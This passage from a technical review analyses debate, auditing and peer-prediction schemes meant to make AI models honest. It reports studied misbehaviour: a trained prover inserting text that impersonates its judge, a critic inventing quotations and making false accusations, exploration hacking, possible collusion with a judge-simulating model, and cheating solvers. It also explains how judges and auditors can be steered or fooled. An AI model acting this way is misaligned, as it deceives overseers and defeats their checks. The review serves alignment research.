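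The guarantee is that, in an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where the prover commits first and the estimator replies, the prover's answer is correct with probability above 1 − 5ε. Payoffs here are in units of the initial reward, which is 1/ρ^(d+1) for d levels of decomposition. An honest prover averages at least 1 − 2ε against any estimator. A prover that gets a share γ of questions wrong averages at most 1 − γ + ε against a good reply. Because the equilibrium is approximate, each side may also fall short of its best payoff by up to ε. These error terms total 5ε, so honesty would be a profitable deviation unless γ is below 5ε.

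These conditions are strict. If ρ is 4, d is 3 and ε is 1%, the initial reward is 1/256. The guarantee that more than 95% of answers are correct then requires both debaters to be within 1/25,600 of their best payoffs, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. It also requires provability and stability to each hold for all but about 1 in 25,600 questions.

The result also holds only on average over questions, and the estimator's winning reply depends on the prover's strategy. The proof constructs that reply using a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but not how to train one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against a nearly optimal reply. Their bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim,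 so each step can have only a handful.

### Testing how sensitive an argument is

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems without probability estimates.

1. The prover answers the question, breaks it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. It loses at once if these statements don't imply its answer under the agreed rule.
2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to false statements about the sub-claims. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, the prover loses.
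3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation, and the prover defends what it said about that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After d levels, the judge answers the final sub-claim. The prover wins if the judge agrees with it.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really do, so the prover has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random finds a false statement with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. The sensitivity is the inverse of this probability, about 4 here, and depends on how much support the prover reports.

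| Papers said to support the claim | False statements needed if the claim is false | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

With 50 papers, a single false statement decides the vote, and a challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. A limit of 4 therefore rules out the last two arguments in the table.

For other rules, the challenger gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of false statements that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest sum of weights that allows this is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues show that the sensitivity is at most ρ exactly when the rule is ρ-stable.

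The proof that the protocol catches false answers follows from these weights. If the prover's answer is wrong but its statements imply it, some of the statements must be false, and correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their total weight is therefore at least 1. The sum of all weights is at most ρ, so a challenger that picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights lands on a false one with probability of at least 1/ρ. The prover must then defend a false statement at the next level, where the same argument applies. After d levels, the judge faces a false final statement, or the prover has already lost, with probability of at least

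(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64, so 293 runs catch it at least once with probability at least 99%. That is far fewer runs than the 99³ = 970,299 final claims in the full argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions, because any such protocol needs a number of verdicts that grows in proportion to ρ^d.

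Unlike the prover-estimator guarantee, this result holds for every individual question, and the challenger doesn't need to know the prover's strategy. It also doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

### How far honesty is dominant

Li and colleagues state that following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters. For the prover, it is weakly dominant if the prover can answer the sub-claims and knows an argument that passes the sensitivity check. The table shows the prover's chance of winning a single run with ρ = 4 and d = 3.

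| Challenger's behaviour | Prover defends the correct answer | Prover defends a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Samples as prescribed | 100% | at most 98.4% |
| Always picks the first sub-claim | 100% | up to 100% |

Honesty has an advantage of at least 1/64 against the prescribed challenger. This advantage disappears if the prover can predict which sub-claim the challenger will choose, because it can then describe that sub-claim truthfully and make its false statements elsewhere.

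The claim is weaker for the challenger. If the prover is honest, the challenger loses whatever it does, so it has no reason to sample as prescribed. If the prover always puts its false statements at the end of the list, a challenger that looks there first can win every run, while prescribed sampling may win only 1 run in 64. Sampling is therefore not even weakly dominant in a single run. The theorem does guarantee the challenger a minimum chance of winning against any dishonest prover. Sampling is approximately dominant only in the repeated version, where 293 runs raise that minimum to 99% and no other strategy can do better by more than 1 percentage point.

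A designer may not need to train the challenger, since its task is a calculation followed by a random draw. Ordinary software could do this wherever the calculation is feasible. The prover would then face a fixed opponent, and a correct main answer would be better than a wrong one by at least 1/64.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the main answer. Suppose 70 of the 99 papers support a claim, and the prover correctly names 66 of them but says that the other four do not support it. The challenger samples only from the 66, so the prover wins every time despite four false statements.

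Close questions cause a more serious problem. If exactly 50 papers support the claim, an honest prover reports 50, fails the sensitivity check and always loses. A prover that reports 66 makes 16 false statements, passes the check and may win about 98% of single runs. Defending the wrong answer with 17 false statements may work almost as well. The theorem excludes such questions, but a training set might include them. Requiring the prover to win hundreds of runs would defeat both lies, but the honest report would still lose. The designer therefore needs to remove close questions or reward the prover for declining to answer them.

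Li and colleagues also say that training is much more stable and tractable for dominant strategies than for Stackelberg equilibria, but they report no experiment and cite no study to support this. The earlier regret bound does favour strict dominance, but it weakens as the margin shrinks. With a margin of 1/64 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for exponential weights still allows the prover to defend wrong answers in about 11% of the first million rounds.

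### Random and systematic judge errors

Both theorems assume the judge never errs. The calculations below, which are in neither paper, show what happens to the second protocol when the judge makes mistakes.

Let q be the probability that a run catches a lie and η the probability that the judge's verdict flips at random. An honest prover wins a run with probability 1 − η. A lying prover wins if the run misses the lie and the judge is right, or if the run catches the lie and the judge is wrong. The difference between the two is

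(1 − η) − [(1 − q)(1 − η) + qη] = q(1 − 2η).

Random errors therefore shrink the honest prover's lead but never reverse it while η is below one half. An error rate of 1% reduces the lead from 1.56 percentage points (1/64) to 1.53. Most of the error doesn't affect the lead because it lowers the honest prover's and the lying prover's chances of winning by nearly the same amount.

If the prover has to win every run, random errors do more harm when runs are repeated. The table assumes that q is 1/64 and that errors are independent between runs.

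| Judge | Honest, one run | Lying, one run | Honest, all 64 runs | Lying, all 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 37% |
| Flips 1% of verdicts at random | 99% | 97.5% | 53% | 19% |
| Wrongly rejects 2% of the honest prover's final claims, with no other errors | 98% | 98.4% | 27% | 37% |

With random flips of 1%, an honest prover still does much better than a lying one, but it fails almost half the time. Over 293 runs, it would win every run only 5% of the time. A better rule allows some losses. In 1,000 runs, an honest prover loses about 10 and a lying one about 25. If the designer allows up to 17 losses, an honest prover passes about 99% of the time and a lying one about 5%. During training, the average verdict is enough, because honesty still has the higher average.

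The last row shows a systematic error. The honest prover's argument rests on claims that the judge tends to doubt, while the lying prover has found an argument whose true parts the judge always accepts. Lying now wins more often, and extra runs only make its advantage clearer. In this example, the incentive reverses when the judge wrongly rejects more than 1.56% of the honest prover's final claims. Longer debates can settle harder questions, but they tolerate much less bias. With six levels instead of three, q falls to 1/4,096, and a rejection rate above 0.024% reverses the incentive.

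A debater that knows the judge's weaknesses can also use a rare error to decide the debate. Suppose every claim in the majority example rests on 66 supporting papers, which gives 66³ = 287,496 true final claims after three levels, and the judge consistently rejects 1% of them. A challenger that samples at random reaches a rejected claim in about 1% of runs, but one that knows where those claims are can steer towards one every time, so the honest prover always loses. If software does the sampling, the challenger can't steer, but the prover still chooses how to break up the question and can look for false claims that the judge accepts.

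The prover-estimator theorem is also sensitive to judge error. If rewards are off by at most δ, an exact Stackelberg equilibrium under them is a 2δ-approximate equilibrium under the correct rewards, by the same reasoning as in the 2δ bound. In the earlier example with ε at 1%, the theorem is certain to apply only if δ is below about 0.00002, which is how much a 0.002% chance of a flipped verdict in the last round shifts the average reward. Larger errors need not break the equilibrium, but the theorem no longer covers them.

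*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that debaters can steer human judges. In the experiment, 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical tricks: extra length, unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing that anchors later judgment. Across all four tricks, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used one (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

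That shift is more than five times the 1.56-point lead in the example, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues' participants judged whole cases, whereas the final claims in a recursive debate should be much simpler. The researchers also kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six language models, which may have made the effect larger. But no debater had trained against these judges, and one that had could find more effective tricks. Only one side used a trick in each debate, so the study doesn't show whether the effects would cancel if both sides did.

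Debate can still improve human judgment overall. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started from a false general belief. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve when a single AI expert argued for one answer. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

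The human judges were still wrong in 42% of cases, while the theorems assume a judge who makes no errors. Combining judges may help. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. This may be because the models make the same mistakes, which voting can't remove.

### What a safety case needs besides an equilibrium

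A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument makes four main claims:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
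- In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Its error rate stays low after deployment.
- The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

A theorem like those above supports only part of the second claim. As evidence for the first, the developer can observe that training has stopped improving the agents, but the agents may have settled on a local equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards, but say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust ones. One suggested test is to keep training the challenger against a fixed prover and see whether the prover's reward falls. Dominance doesn't remove this problem, because training can't reinforce honest answers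 that a model never tries.

The second claim also depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry about systematic error. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Developers could check judges' verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but judges who do well there may do worse on other subjects. Buhl and colleagues also imagine a model that simulates the human judges during training, but that model might misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

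Even a perfect judge of individual claims could accept a bad argument. A prover might use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the final sub-claim would miss the inconsistency. Some true answers may also be hard to break into sub-claims. An experienced researcher, for example, may know from many past cases that a plan will fail without being able to give a step-by-step argument.

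For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training throughout deployment, so that the agent faces the same incentives as before. For the fourth, they limit the agent to an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, after which it sends back a research report and the developers reset the system. Repeated debates then check the report. This setup tolerates occasional errors, but the argument fails where a few bad actions could cause great harm. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind yet.

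### Experiments that train debaters

Until recently, most experiments used debate only to help a judge evaluate existing models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain in judges' accuracy from training the debaters. Without training, the benefit seems to depend on the models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), adding a critic raised a weak judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and tasks and had no effect in the other two.

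The most informative training runs so far come from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same model played both the prover, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which wrote a short reply. The prover's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The experiment shows what happens when a model is trained with a judge that makes mistakes, but it doesn't test either theorem because the game has no sub-claims or sensitivity check.

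Without a critic, the prover learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and it began to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the prover's accuracy stayed near its peak.

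| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check. The improvement in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The steadier accuracy matters more in practice, since a designer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

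The critic also exploited the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote ever longer replies and won on almost all problems. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the designer restricts the players. They also describe a concurrent project with easier problems, in which the prover became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with false criticisms.

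The critic's behaviour fits the analysis of ties. With a perfect judge, a critic does equally well whether it attacks a correct solution or concedes. An imperfect judge sometimes rewards such attacks, which breaks the tie in favour of dishonesty. In most runs, the critic's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it had learned to object to ambiguous wording in the problems. These objections occasionally won it a few of the eight verdicts.

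Training also overrode bad instructions. When prompted to give wrong answers, the prover started with much lower accuracy but rose to a similar peak. This is encouraging evidence about the incentives, though a prompt is a milder form of misalignment than a learned goal.

The critic became more dishonest when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations from the prover's solution and falsely accused the prover of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed these claims. Letting the prover reply to the critic brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge, but its replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

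In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward instead depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict. Debate requires the critic both to recognise the truth and to convince the judge of it, and the critic found the second much harder to learn.

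## Auditing and peer prediction: honesty that depends on the other models

A critic in debate comments on every answer. Inspecting every answer carefully often takes too many resources, so a designer may let a second model choose which ones to inspect. The designer can also skip inspection and score models by how their answers relate to one another. Either way, a model's incentive to be honest depends on how other models behave, and therefore on their rewards.

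### The solver-auditor game

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from the economics of law enforcement, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In the paper's game, a solver either answers honestly or cheats, for instance by giving a persuasive wrong answer. An auditor either audits the answer or lets it pass, without knowing whether the solver cheated. In the simplest version, an audit always reveals the truth.

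The solver gets r_A unless the auditor catches it cheating, in which case it gets r_M. Cheating also earns it an extra Ω, the temptation, which represents the reward ordinary training gives to persuasive wrong answers. The auditor gets r_catch for catching a cheat. It loses r_audit for every audit and a further r_fp if the audited answer was honest. The table uses r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = 1, r_fp = 0.6 and r_audit = 0.2.

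| Solver | Auditor | Solver's reward | Auditor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Audits | 1 | −0.8 |
| Honest | Lets it pass | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats | Audits | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cheats | Lets it pass | 1.5 | 0 |

No combination of pure actions is stable. If the solver is honest, the auditor does best to stop auditing. The solver then gains by cheating, the auditor gains by auditing again, and the solver returns to honesty. The only equilibrium is mixed, and each player's indifference fixes the other's behaviour:

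- If the auditor audits with probability q, cheating earns the solver r_A + Ω − q(r_A − r_M) on average, and honesty earns r_A. The two are equal when q = Ω/(r_A − r_M) = 0.5/2 = 0.25.
- If the solver is honest with probability p, an audit earns the auditor (1 − p)r_catch − p·r_fp − r_audit on average, and letting the answer pass earns 0. The two are equal when p = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp) = 0.8/1.6 = 0.5.

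The solver thus cheats half the time, and three quarters of the cheating goes unnoticed, so 37.5% of all answers are undetected cheats.

A harsher penalty makes this worse. If r_M falls from −1 to −4, the audit rate drops from 25% to 10%, but the solver still cheats half the time, because how often it cheats depends only on the auditor's rewards. Undetected cheats rise to 45% of answers. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspection, but people also responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

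As in the mixed equilibrium of Game B, an error in one player's reward changes the other player's behaviour. If the proxy subtracts 0.4 per audit from the auditor's reward instead of 0.2, the solver's honesty falls from 50% to 37.5%. Raising only r_catch, the reward for a catch, from 1 to 2 increases honesty from 50% to 69%. For the solver to be honest 95% of the time, r_catch would have to be 15.4.

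### A fixed audit rate

A designer can instead have ordinary software audit 30% of answers at random. Cheating then earns the solver 1.5 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.9 on average, while honesty earns 1. The solver's payoff no longer depends on any other player's choice, so honesty is strictly dominant, with a margin of 0.1. Harsher penalties now widen that margin, and lowering r_M to −4 would raise it to 1.

With the original penalty, the margin is so small that a modest error can reverse the result. If the temptation is actually 0.7, cheating earns 1.1 and is strictly dominant by the same margin of 0.1. In equilibrium, a trained auditor would respond to the larger temptation by auditing 35% of answers, and the solver would still be honest half the time.

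| Auditing | Honest answers if Ω = 0.5 | Honest answers if Ω = 0.7 | Undetected cheats if Ω = 0.5 | Undetected cheats if Ω = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained auditor, in equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Fixed rate of 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Fixed rate of 40% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If Ω can take only these two values, the 30% rate produces more honest answers on average than the trained auditor whenever Ω = 0.5 is the more likely value. Auditing 10 more answers in every 100 deters cheating at both values, but a designer needs an upper limit on the temptation to choose a safe rate. Audit errors also reduce the margin by which the expected punishment exceeds the temptation. If audits are right 90% of the time, the expected punishment at a 30% rate falls from 0.6 to 0.48, which is less than the temptation of 0.5, and cheating becomes dominant.

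Agarwal and colleagues also propose a protocol that combines a trained auditor with random checks. The auditor flags suspicious answers, and a more reliable but more expensive judge reviews all of them. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, and neither the solver nor the auditor can predict which ones. If the auditor never flags anything, these checks can still expose the solver's errors, and the designer can penalise the auditor for missing them. Agarwal and colleagues compare the protocol to a 2012 result by the economist David Rahman, who showed that planting occasional violations can keep a monitor honest.

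If the judge makes no mistakes and the random share is 30%, the solver does better by being honest, by a margin of at least 0.1, whatever the auditor does. This guarantee fails if the judge is right only 90% of the time. Suppose the auditor flags every honest answer and no dishonest ones. A cheating solver then gets a guilty verdict 27% of the time, and an honest one 10% of the time. The difference of 17 percentage points is worth 0.34 to the solver, which is again less than the temptation.

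### How much slack to leave

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal, such as a benefits agency or a bank, that announces its audit rates before applicants decide whether to misstate their circumstances. In the model, if there are several equilibria, applicants play the one worst for the principal.

In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An applicant entitled to 1 can falsely claim 2 but risks a penalty of 4, and each audit costs the principal 1. If the principal audits a share p of the higher claims, this applicant gets 2 − 4p on average by lying and 1 by telling the truth, so the threshold is p = 1/4. The principal's average utility is 2 − p/2 if everyone tells the truth and only p if every applicant claims the higher payment.

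Just above the threshold, the principal's utility is close to 15/8. At the threshold of exactly 1/4, applicants are indifferent and may all claim the higher payment, which leaves the principal with a utility of 1/4. The example has no best audit rate because the principal gains by moving closer to the threshold but can lose most of its utility on reaching it.

Das and colleagues recommend a rate slightly above the threshold, which is safe when the principal knows the payoffs exactly. If it doesn't, it can audit more often with little loss of utility. At a rate of 30%, the principal's utility is 1.85, only 0.025 below the maximum, and applicants stay truthful even if a false claim is worth up to 0.2 more to them than the principal assumed. At a rate barely above 25%, a much smaller error would lower the principal's utility by about 1.6. The extra audits therefore raise expected utility if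 the chance of such an error is above about 1.5%.

Das and colleagues also prove that harsher penalties or cheaper audits can only help the principal. The principal commits to its audit rate, so the paradox of penalties doesn't arise. If the penalty is harsher, the principal can audit less without changing the applicants' incentives.

A fixed number of audits gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed rate. Suppose the principal in the example has 100 applicants and spreads 20 audits over those who claim the higher payment. If everyone is truthful, 50 applicants make that claim and 40% of them are audited, so a false claim would earn only 0.4. If everyone makes the higher claim, the audit rate falls to 20% and a false claim earns 1.2, more than telling the truth. Both outcomes are equilibria. A theorem by Das and colleagues implies that with 25 audits or fewer, no way of allocating them removes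 the dishonest equilibrium. With 26, a false claim earns at most 0.96 even if everyone makes the higher claim, so honesty is dominant. AI agents that share a limited inspection budget could lower one another's audit rates in the same way.

The principal might also adjust its audit rates after seeing how many applicants make each claim. Das and colleagues prove that such adaptive auditing is no better than the best fixed rates if no single applicant can noticeably affect the totals and penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. The theorem also assumes that the principal knows the applicants' payoffs. A principal who has underestimated how much applicants gain by cheating can still raise the audit rate after seeing more cheating than expected.

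### Adaptive rewards

Agarwal and colleagues point out that their mixed equilibrium generally isn't a stable attractor, as we would expect from the earlier result on learning, and that training may be unable to reach it. They therefore try to keep the models near a non-equilibrium state where the solver is honest and the auditor rarely audits. Because models change gradually in training, a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards may be able to correct each drift before it goes far.

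An experiment tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a solver and an auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. A hidden set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

The controller chose among eight sets of rewards, some of which encouraged abstention and others more auditing. It trained the solver and then the auditor with the chosen rewards for 75 steps each, and measured the results on separate problems. A correct program that the auditor left alone scored 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1. The controller then chose again, favouring sets that had recently done well while still trying those whose performance was uncertain. It repeated this cycle 80 times.

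Agarwal and colleagues define the solver's hallucination rate as the share of all its outputs, counting abstentions, that are wrong programs.

| Training method | Hallucination rate on separate problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

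The adaptive method's rate is 52% lower than that of the best baseline, the fixed default rewards. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, its rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for the fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

Much of the improvement came from abstaining more often. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver solved fewer problems overall than the one trained on rewards of 0 or 1, and it scored lower than the untrained model on the designer's measure of value. But it chose well when to abstain. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% overall.

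Two of the baselines gave no reward for abstaining, so comparisons with them, including the 32% figure, mix the effect of adaptive rewards with the effect of rewarding abstention. Rewarding abstention can greatly reduce hallucinations by itself. A solver trained without an auditor and given a reward of 0.1 for abstaining abstained on 97.5% of problems, which cut its hallucination rate to 1%. The default rewards also included 0.1 for abstaining, so comparisons with them are the fairest. Each method had only one training run.

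The run with default rewards failed because the auditor almost stopped inspecting programs, abstaining 99.7% of the time by the 46th cycle. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of correct programs, which left the auditor too little incentive to inspect. But about 60% of the solver's outputs on the separate problems were still wrong at the end of the run, so the auditor probably had many errors to catch. The rewards may also have been at fault, since the auditor received no penalty for abstaining on a wrong program but a penalty of 2 for an invalid test. When the auditor abstained, the solver earned 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for a wrong one, the same as for abstaining, so attempting every problem was weakly dominant for the solver.

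It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. Its final estimates of the eight sets' values were almost equal, ranging from 0.260 to 0.278. None of the baselines switched between sets at random, so the benefit may have come simply from varying the sets.

### How peer prediction scores an answer

An audit needs some way to establish the truth, whereas peer prediction uses only the models' answers. Economists developed peer prediction to elicit honest reports from people, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

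The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict what others will say. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, but many people say 3. Someone who understands why it is 4 can often guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to expect others to say 4.

Each round involves a source, whose answer earns the score, a target, whose answer needs predicting, and an expert, which can be a much weaker model:

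1. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's answer.
2. It estimates the same probability again after seeing the source's answer.
3. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

The procedure repeats this for different pairs of models and all experts, then adds up the scores. As printed, the basic algorithm also pairs each model with itself, which would reward answers for being hard to guess. The proof and a second version of the algorithm leave those pairs out.

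Suppose two models answer a question for which "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and each independently reaches the right answer 80% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An expert using these probabilities gives the target's answer a probability of 50% before seeing the source's answer, then 68% if the two answers match or 32% if they don't. The source scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when they agree and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 when they disagree.

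| Source's strategy | Chance of agreement with an honest target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its own answer | 68% | 0.066 |
| Always says "yes" | 50% | −0.069 |
| Reports the opposite of its own answer | 32% | −0.205 |

Honesty leads by about 0.136. An error in the expert's first estimate wouldn't change this lead, because that estimate doesn't depend on the source's report. Such an error is harmless in the same way as the bonus for having a partner that cuts corners. Errors in the second estimate, however, can change which strategy is best.

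Honesty's lead also depends on what the other models do. If some of them report the opposite of their own answers, a model does better by being honest than by reversing its own answers only if more than half of the others are honest. Peer prediction therefore has a belief threshold, as Game B does.

### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues adapt a known result for peer prediction. If all models and experts share the same correct beliefs about how the models' answers relate to one another, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for every model to report its own answer and every expert to report its true probabilities. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. The proof shows that a model can't gain by being the only one to misreport, but not that it must lose, so the equilibrium's margin may be zero.

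Models trained on different data are unlikely to have identical beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem that relaxes this assumption. It allows the participants' and experts' beliefs to differ, as long as they are drawn independently from the same population and the differences between them are bounded. With enough participants and experts, honesty is an ε-Bayesian Nash equilibrium with high probability. In a large and varied pool, a participant gains little from tailoring a lie to one listener's beliefs.

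The theorem requires many participants and experts. The number depends on I₀, which limits how strongly one model's answer can affect the probability of another's, and L₀, which limits how far beliefs can differ. If I₀ and L₀ add up to 2, ε is 0.1, the question has four possible answers and the guarantee must hold with 95% probability, the theorem requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. A step in the proof contains ε² instead of ε, which would raise the requirement several times over. For free-form answers of about 1,000 characters, the stated formula gives more than a million. The theorem doesn't cover smaller pools, though they may work in practice.

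### Training on peer-prediction scores

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and kept the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of this model then answered questions to generate new training data, with one copy instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about one-sixtieth the size. The researchers then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, using a method that makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely.

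This training recovered most of the accuracy that the deceptive fine-tuning had removed. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a model that judged the answers directly, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

The result is encouraging but tests only part of the guarantee. Three of the four models that produced the answers were honest, and the researchers collected the scored answers before training began. The experiment therefore shows that the scores favour honesty when most other models are honest, but not how several models would behave after training on these scores together. For a related scheme, Chen and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that the agents' policies converge to a truthful Nash equilibrium. However, their regret bound compares each agent only with the best fixed truthful strategy, not with untruthful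 ones.

In separate tests, Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four models were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least half the models were deceptive, which is close to the threshold in the example. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, a model that switched to deception while the others didn't change generally scored lower, even if the other three were already deceptive. This looks more like dominance, but it is an average result for one combination of models.

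Qiu and colleagues report that peer prediction detects deception better when the expert is much weaker than the models it scores. They attribute this to the weak expert relying more on the source because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading source reduces its accuracy more. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were 100 times the expert's size.

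The scores are much less reliable for single questions. When two copies of a model answered the same question, one honestly and one deceptively, the honest copy scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models. The scores' reliability also depends on the choice of expert. In another test, their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A designer can compare experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, but the best expert on those may not be the best on questions whose answers nobody can check.

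### Uninformative answers and shared errors

Peer prediction has equilibria in which the answers carry no information. If every model in the example always says "yes", an expert that has learned this predicts "yes" with certainty before and after seeing the source's answer. Every source then scores 0 whatever it reports, so none gains by becoming honest. If all models instead report the opposite of their own answers, they agree 68% of the time and score 0.066, the same as if all were honest.

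The theorem implies that honesty scores at least as well as these equilibria, but only if the expert adjusts to what the models do. Suppose the expert instead keeps the probabilities that are right for honest models. If every model always says "yes", each scores 0.31, more than four times the honest score, and a model that switched to honesty alone would average −0.069. This uninformative outcome is then a strict equilibrium. The experts in the experiments received no further training, but their prompts included three earlier questions with the models' answers, which might reveal such a simple pattern.

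Even in the honest equilibrium, models report what they believe, which may be wrong. The score can also reward errors that models share. Suppose the wording of each question contains a cue that all the models recognise but the expert doesn't. The cue points to "yes" and "no" equally often and is unrelated to the truth. If all the models follow the cue, they always agree, and an expert that has noticed this raises the probability it gives the target's actual answer from 50% to 100%. Each model then scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, about ten times the honest score. If one model alone returned to its own answer, it would disagree with the others half the time. In those cases the expert would give the target's actual answer a probability of 0%, which makes the logarithmic score infinitely negative, so following the cue is a strict equilibrium. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each model's report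 depends only on its own answer.

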